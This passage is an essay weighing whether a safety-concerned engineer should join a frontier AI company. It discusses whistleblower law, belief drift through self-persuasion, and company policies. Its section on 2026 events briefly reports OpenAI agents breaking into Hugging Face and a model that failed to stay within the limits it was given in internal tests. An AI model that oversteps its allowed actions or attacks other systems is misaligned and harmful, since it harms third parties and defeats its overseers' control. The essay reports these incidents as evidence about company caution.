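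The danger must also be large. *Labor Code section 1107*, on Public.Law, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Examples include expert-level help with a biological weapon and a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The text on FindLaw requires the employee to have reasonable cause to believe that the danger is "specific and substantial". It covers reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's managers and colleagues with power to investigate, but doesn't list journalists or the public.

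Coxon's thread would probably have failed several of these criteria. He warned the public about where the race was heading, and told Mills he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors.

Large developers must also give the smaller group a way to report anonymously inside the company. The company must update the whistleblower monthly on its investigation and share the reports with its officers and directors at least quarterly, except any whom the report accuses (Tech Policy Press, *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*). An employee who sues successfully under these protections can recover her lawyers' fees (LegiScan, *Bill Text*). Employers must also give all staff written notice of their rights every year (Greenberg Traurig, *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, 2025). Contractors get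 no whistleblower protection because legislators removed them from the bill (California State Assembly analysis).

### How colleagues change beliefs

80,000 Hours thinks a new employee is unlikely to reverse her views completely, since people at the leading companies are at least somewhat concerned about AI risk. But if she joins thinking the company takes the danger too lightly, she may come to take it more lightly herself, partly for social reasons. At work she would hear the company's arguments every day and its critics' arguments much less often. She might also have to defend the company to recruits, customers or friends who ask how she can work there.

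People who argue for a position tend to come to believe it, even when someone else assigned it to them. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) tested this with 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international debating tournaments. The organisers randomly assigned each team to argue for or against a motion, such as one regretting the EU's freedom of movement. Debaters had 15 minutes to prepare. Before anyone spoke, they estimated how likely it was that certain factual claims, each helpful to one side, were true, and that teams arguing for the motion would win most of the parallel debates. More accurate answers gave them a better chance of a cash prize. They also divided up to €10 between a neutral charity and one that favoured a side.

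At the start of the tournament, both groups held the same beliefs about the facts. After the 15 minutes, debaters rated claims that helped their own side about 7 percentage points more likely to be true than their opponents did. The gap in confidence about the other rooms was about 6 points. Both effects are modest, at about a quarter of a standard deviation, and are about a fifth of the average effect in comparable laboratory studies. There was no clear effect on charity donations before the debate.

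Listening to the other side for an hour did little to undo the effect. Afterwards the gap in factual beliefs was about 5 points, and the gap in confidence had grown to about 8. Raising the prize from €5 to €50 didn't significantly reduce either gap. More experienced and successful debaters shifted less in their factual beliefs but no less in their confidence. The adjudicators, who come from the same community, predicted the effect, so knowing about it is evidently not enough to prevent it. It arose partly because debaters put more effort into finding arguments for their own side and didn't allow for this when they judged the facts.

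A job might shift the engineer's beliefs less than debating shifted the debaters'. Unlike the debaters, she would choose her side, so if her colleagues are less worried than she is, some of the difference may reflect who applies. She would also start with strong opinions about AI, whereas most debaters had probably thought little about the claims they judged. But debaters argued a side for about an hour and then got a new motion, while she would stay on the same side for two years with her income depending on it. The tournaments don't show whether the effect would build up over that time or level off after the first week.

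The experiment studied people who had to persuade others, so it is more relevant to a fallback job in press or sales than to one adjusting training data, which involves little persuasion. Schwardmann and colleagues also found that debaters whose beliefs happened to match their assigned side scored higher. If that holds in sales, the employees who believe most in the product will do best, and a company that promotes good performers will unintentionally promote believers.

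Some AI company employees remain very worried. After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10% without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put it at 70% (Free Press Journal). Both work on safety, so their jobs give them reasons to keep thinking about the danger, which a pretraining engineer's job might not.

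Coxon's account suggests that a person can stay frightened of AI and still be persuaded to keep building it. In his thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* published in Turkish, he wrote that many people at OpenAI hadn't deeply absorbed the risks, while people at Anthropic understood them well but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to build the technology themselves. He told Mills that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped to justify pressing on. If he is right, an engineer at Anthropic could track her estimate of the danger for years, find it unchanged, and not notice that she had stopped believing anyone could slow down.

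### Telling learning from co-option

An insider who becomes less worried about AI may simply have learned something, and 80,000 Hours grants that colleagues may have good arguments. It is reasonable for someone who spends two years at the centre of AI development to change their views because of what they learn there.

A rule of probability can help the engineer tell learning from co-option. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. If she thinks evidence from inside the company is as likely as not to lower her estimate to 10%, she must also think it is as likely as not to raise it to 30%, because her possible future estimates have to average 20%. So if she expects the job to make her less worried on average, either she already has grounds to lower her estimate today or she is predicting her own co-option.

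The same reasoning applies to evidence about lab employees. Researchers could ask new staff how dangerous they think AI is before they start and again two years later. If their worry fell on average, they might have been won over, or they might have arrived too worried and learned better. To tell which, the researchers would need a comparison group, such as outside evaluators who test the same models and own no shares in the companies. If both groups became equally calm, that would point towards learning.

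The engineer can run a rougher version on herself. Before her first day, she could write down how likely she thinks a catastrophe is, whether she thinks companies could slow down together, and the best arguments she has heard for working at one, noting why she rejects any of them. If she later accepts an argument she had rejected, she can reread her reasons and ask what has changed. A new experimental result is a good reason to change her mind. If the only change is that people she likes keep repeating the argument, she has probably been co-opted. A long run of revisions in her employer's favour is also suspicious, because a person who is learning should sometimes find things worse than she expected.

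She should also write down what would make her leave, in terms that a friend outside the company could check. For example, she could decide to leave if the company releases a model without safeguards it had publicly promised, if a manager tells her not to put a safety concern in writing, or if she hasn't moved to a safety team by the end of 2028. A condition like "if the company becomes reckless" is too vague, because she would be judging what counts as reckless after two years of the influences she is trying to guard against.

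Coxon would have passed all three tests and stayed. He hadn't seen Anthropic cut corners, and a week before he quit he had arranged a move from pretraining to safety research. He left because of where he thought the whole industry was going. So besides a list of conditions, she needs a review date, when she asks whether she would accept the job if it were offered that day. The best time for the review is just after a large block of shares vests, when leaving costs her least.

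Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written at length about the risk of AI systems seeking power, left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in late 2025 to help design the character of its Claude models. When he moved, he announced several precautions. Anthropic would have to approve what he published about his work there, but he could write freely about everything else, including AI, as long as he made clear that he spoke only for himself. He would keep its communications staff informally updated on what he planned to write about AI. If he couldn't do roughly the public writing he wanted, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave.

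He also put his views on record before he started, so readers can compare them with what he says later. He gave AI a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future and wrote that no company, Anthropic included, had an adequate plan for building superintelligence. He planned to keep talking to people with different views of AI, but he wouldn't promise never to move towards his colleagues' opinions, since he had no strong reason to distrust his future conclusions.

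Carlsmith was less strict about money. He planned to keep his spending and commitments low enough that he would be comfortable if he left, or if Anthropic's equity and his other AI-related investments lost value. But he also planned to accept the equity, partly to donate more and partly for his own security and freedom, and to reconsider later whether to give it up. A commenter objected that someone who might have to judge a model unsafe shouldn't stand to lose a fortune by saying so. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real but kept his plan.

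A junior engineer probably can't negotiate terms about public writing the way an established author can. She can more easily copy the financial precaution, which matches 80,000 Hours' advice. On the example's figures, if she lived from the start on the take-home pay from a $150,000 nonprofit salary, she could leave after two years and keep the same flat, though she would save less.

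## Whether the choice depends on the company

An account manager who sells a frontier company's coding product to banks does good only if the company's success is a good thing, as 80,000 Hours argued about such jobs. The same is mostly true of the engineer, since she would be making a company stronger whichever offer she took.

### A careful company at the frontier

Holden Karnofsky defends Anthropic on the grounds that a company can reduce some risks only if its models are competitive. In a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he cited Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that make it much harder to trick a model into giving dangerous help. Getting such filters to function at all takes a lot of work, and making them cheap enough for rivals to adopt takes more. He also cited Clio, Anthropic's system for studying how people use its models while protecting customers' privacy. Its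 findings can inform the public even if no other company copies the method.

Staff who work on safety aren't helping the company compete, which Karnofsky's interviewer called a "safety tax". A few years earlier, Karnofsky wasn't sure that a company could put staff on safety work and still keep up. He now thinks Anthropic manages because many of its best people joined because they wanted it to do safety work, and their talent helps it compete.

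If he is right, the account manager's sales help safety, but only if Anthropic keeps spending some of its resources on safety, which she doesn't control. When his interviewer suggested that fiercer competition might soon absorb nearly all of Anthropic's resources, Karnofsky called this "a very strong possibility". He thought people could change what they were doing if that happened. But an engineer who left then couldn't undo the improvements she had already helped make to the models.

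### The reply that every such company races

Critics answer that Anthropic can't stay at the frontier without racing, and that another strong competitor makes everyone else hurry. 80,000 Hours partly agrees, because it thinks all these companies face the same huge commercial pressure to build more powerful AI quickly, which makes them behave more alike.

Karnofsky's answer is based on his belief that most of the people racing don't want to slow down. He told Wiblin that if Anthropic withdrew, its rivals would be delighted, because they would have a better chance of winning and could more easily recruit people who want to work at the frontier.

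That is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic makes its rivals race, but it doesn't address the work Anthropic does itself. Karnofsky accepted that AI progress would slow if the company left, mostly because its capabilities staff would no longer be working on capabilities. The engineer would be one of those staff, so on his account her work would speed up AI, and what the company does with its position would have to make up for that.

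Events since the interview also count somewhat against Karnofsky's picture of the rivals. OpenAI's chief scientist signed the July 2026 letter on pacing AI development, and OpenAI matched Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators, so at least one competitor may be willing to slow down if others do. Karnofsky could reply that signing a letter requires little sacrifice and that Meta, for one, stayed silent.

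### The company's effect and one's own

When Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic, he was less sure about the company than Karnofsky was. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he judged it probably good for the world on balance. He thought it unusually likely to do useful things that frontier companies are well placed to do, such as sharing alignment research on the newest models, publishing evidence of alarming behaviour and supporting the right regulation. He felt worse about the AI industry when he imagined it without Anthropic, but he warned that this thought experiment is incomplete unless one also imagines what all of Anthropic's staff would be doing instead.

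He doesn't think Anthropic should shut down on its own, for much the same reason as Karnofsky. But he thinks a time may come when it should drop out of the race, and he wishes he were more confident that it would. He is wary of any plan that relies on the company doing the right thing when that would cripple its business.

Carlsmith then argued that the company's overall effect was "not a decisive crux" for him, provided that his own work there did good. As a first approximation, he wrote, an employee strengthens whatever her institution is already doing, so at a harmful institution she should expect to do harm. Her own work can outweigh this if it pushes the other way. Let V be the value of making the company stronger, which is negative if the company does more harm than good. Let s be how much she strengthens it, and d the good her work does apart from that. Her total effect is:

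s × V + d

A safety researcher can have a large d. Carlsmith gave Evan Hubinger and Ethan Perez as examples of people at Anthropic whose work he thinks is right even if the company is harmful overall, and he knows others doing good work at institutions he trusts much less. Suppose a researcher does one unit of harm by strengthening a harmful company and five units of good through her research. Her net effect is four units of good, and it would still be positive if she had considerably underestimated the harm.

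For the account manager, d is close to zero, so the choice depends almost entirely on V. The same is nearly true for the pretraining engineer. If she is wrong about the company, her only separate contribution is perhaps some care over how models learn. Carlsmith's second step is therefore a much stronger defense of taking the job she wanted than of taking either job she has been offered.

She could try to count her later safety work as part of d. Carlsmith expected to learn a great deal at Anthropic even if he didn't stay, and this was an important part of his case for going. But he already had the safety-related job he wanted, so he would be learning while doing useful work. For her, nearly all the good would come later and depend on moving to a safety role, which she might never do.

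Greg Colbourn objected in the comments that Carlsmith had ignored the obvious option of working against the companies, for instance by campaigning for an international treaty. Carlsmith did acknowledge that he might do more good elsewhere, and said that much of his uncertainty came from this, but he chose not to explain his thinking about it. The objection is partly fair, because a job can do some good without being the best one available.

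### Too much talent in one place

Carlsmith also worried that Anthropic already employs too many of the people who care about AI safety. They may come to think alike and hesitate to criticise Anthropic, and the whole field suffers if the company fails. He saw this as a possible reason to think Anthropic is harmful overall. He joined anyway because he thought it was a better place to do the particular work he wanted to do.

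Karnofsky gives more weight to the incentives that recruitment creates. If more than half of the best safety-minded people went to the least responsible companies, being careful would put a company at a disadvantage in hiring. His rough rule is that eight or nine out of ten safety-minded people should join the most responsible company they can find, and one or two should join a company that needs them more. His impression is that people who chose the second kind of company were disappointed more often.

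Both men are talking about people with a choice of safety jobs. The nonprofits turned the engineer down, so they don't lose her if she joins Anthropic, and the worry about concentration counts for less in her case. It still matters somewhat, because she might later have become an independent evaluator or critic, and would now have Anthropic shares and friends there. Karnofsky's rule also helps her less than it seems to. A safety-minded recruit rewards a company for being careful only if the company knows that is why she joined, and a pretraining team may never ask her reasons.

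### What the companies did in 2026

Anthropic's responsible scaling policy used to be the easiest reason to give for trusting the company. *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophe without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic withdrew that commitment on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

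Anthropic now distinguishes between what it plans to do regardless of its rivals and what it recommends for the whole industry. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic has promised to follow the stricter recommendations where it can be confident that its competitors are doing so too. It also publishes Risk Reports on its models and a roadmap of safety goals that it calls "not hard commitments". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance think tank GovAI, says the company dropped its commitment to pause but didn't lower any protection already in place.

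Karnofsky led the rewrite and had been pushing for it for about a year. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he wrote that a voluntary pause had never been a main goal of such policies, and that the original outline let a company continue if its rivals did. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving people a different impression. He also thought the old terms had become unworkable. They seemed to require protection against state-backed attackers once models reached certain abilities, and Anthropic's leaders thought models could well reach them within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to provide that protection without something like a pause, possibly for years.

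Karnofsky also argues that a company that stopped alone would probably seem to be raising a false alarm, because he expects the evidence about risk to stay inconclusive for a long time. In May 2025 Anthropic strengthened its safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from a model was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

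He may be right that the new policy is better. But a job-seeker cares more narrowly about whether the company would keep its published promise, and it didn't. Someone who joined in early 2025 because of the pledge would have lost that reason for being there within about a year. Karnofsky had at least warned, in the July 2025 interview, that anyone who trusted a company because of one ironclad commitment was setting themselves up for disappointment. The explanation for the change should also worry a sceptic, since any company in the race can say that it must keep going because the others will.

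In November Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, although neither its revised policy nor any other pledge required it to. In its older policy, by contrast, the company had promised more than it was willing to do.

Axios reported in August that OpenAI had also paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*). In September, after further incidents, OpenAI announced a broader pause on training and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters then relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had abandoned the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model didn't reliably stay within the limits it was given (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

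Shelving a finished product is expensive, so this is better evidence than a statement of values. Anyone who dismissed OpenAI after 2023 and 2024 should reconsider. But OpenAI paused after its agents had broken into another company and while politicians were watching, so the pauses show much less about whether it would stop before anything went wrong. Anthropic delayed its model in the same political climate. The two companies became more alike, as 80,000 Hours expected, though partly because both became more cautious.

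### What an outsider can find out

Independent ratings are a reasonable place to start. AI Lab Watch, which 80,000 Hours recommends, scored companies on their public behaviour, using criteria such as how well they seemed able to assess their models' dangers and how they governed themselves. The ranking that put Anthropic first is from about 2024, so it doesn't reflect any of the events above. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, publishes a newer comparison, the AI Safety Index, in which outside experts grade the companies.

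Such ratings compare companies' safety practices, but V also depends on other things. A company could have the best safety practices in the industry and still do more than any other to bring powerful AI closer. So someone who thinks all these companies do harm can agree that the top-rated one is the most careful and still think it does harm.

Karnofsky thinks outsiders can judge a company well enough by reading the news. He would show a recruit about 20 things Anthropic has done and ask her to look at them together, giving more weight to decisions than to how people talk. 80,000 Hours also recommends looking at large expenditures and corporate deals. It warns that managers and staff will mostly be honest about the good their company does, but that they work there because they believe in it.

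The public record can omit what a company wants to hide. Carlsmith noted that Anthropic, like OpenAI, once used secret agreements that stopped people from criticising the company, though it has since ended the practice and doesn't enforce the old agreements. Anyone who listed 20 good decisions before the agreements became public would not have known about them. Carlsmith had also heard that Anthropic's staff were overconfident about how far the company would put safety before business, and he didn't think he could assess this until he worked there.

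Anthropic says it will publicly grade its progress on the roadmap, and in April it reported that it had met two of its goals. The company assigns these grades itself, but since April its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold it to its mission, has been able to request outside review of the Risk Reports. If the engineer reads a few of these reviews over a year, she will learn more about how Anthropic treats inconvenient findings than she could learn in an interview.

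Karnofsky advises anyone who can't reach a judgement to trust no AI company, since people can do a great deal for AI safety without trusting one. That works well for a safety researcher. But the case for taking a sales or pretraining job depends almost entirely on V, so distrust is a reason to decline.

### Harm now, good later

If the engineer thinks the company does harm, or can't tell, she may still want to take the job for what it could lead to. 80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* advises against this by default when the work directly causes significant harm. Apart from harm being wrong in itself, it argues that when a plan seems to offer unusually large benefits, they have probably been overestimated. The job may also damage a person's character and make it more acceptable for others to take similar work. And there is often a harmless alternative that is nearly as good.

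80,000 Hours allows exceptions, depending on how far the benefits exceed the harms. Its impression is that many ethicists would permit serious harm if the benefits were about 100 times larger. People who care mostly about results might accept 10 times, and stricter ones might want more than 1,000. Benefits 2 to 5 times larger than the harm may be enough if the harm is a side effect and not the means to the good.

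These thresholds can be applied to the earlier example, in which two years of pretraining work added an average of 0.3 years of safety work. The right-hand column gives the number of years of capabilities work whose harm one year of safety work would have to outweigh.

| Standard | Benefits divided by harms | Capabilities years one safety year must outweigh |
|---|---|---|
| Break even | 1 | 6.7 |
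| Harm is only a side effect | 2 to 5 | 13 to 33 |
| Mostly concerned with results | 10 | 67 |
| Many ethicists | 100 | 670 |
| Strict | 1,000 | 6,700 |

Ryan Kidd currently puts that number between 10 and 100. Her plan breaks even throughout that range and meets the side-effect standard over most of it, but never comes close to 100 times.

She can fairly claim to meet the side-effect standard, because she would learn just as much if the model she worked on were no better than the last. But 80,000 Hours also asks whether the people made worse off have consented, and advises against most jobs that fail this test unless the benefits are overwhelming. Everyone alive bears the risk from powerful AI, and hardly anyone has agreed to it. In its own example of someone in finance who gives away a quarter of a $200,000 salary, the charity estimated that the donations did over 50 times as much good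 as the job did harm, and still didn't think that clearly settled the matter.

80,000 Hours is a little more open to cases like the one Wiblin raised with Mowshowitz, in which an animal advocate works in factory farming, but it prefers positions that don't involve harming the animals directly. At an AI company, a safety or security role fits that preference much better than a pretraining role.

These tests don't apply if the company's success is good. If Karnofsky is right about Anthropic, pretraining there isn't a harmful job, and the engineer only has to ask whether she could do something better. Benjamin Todd was suspicious of this convenient conclusion.
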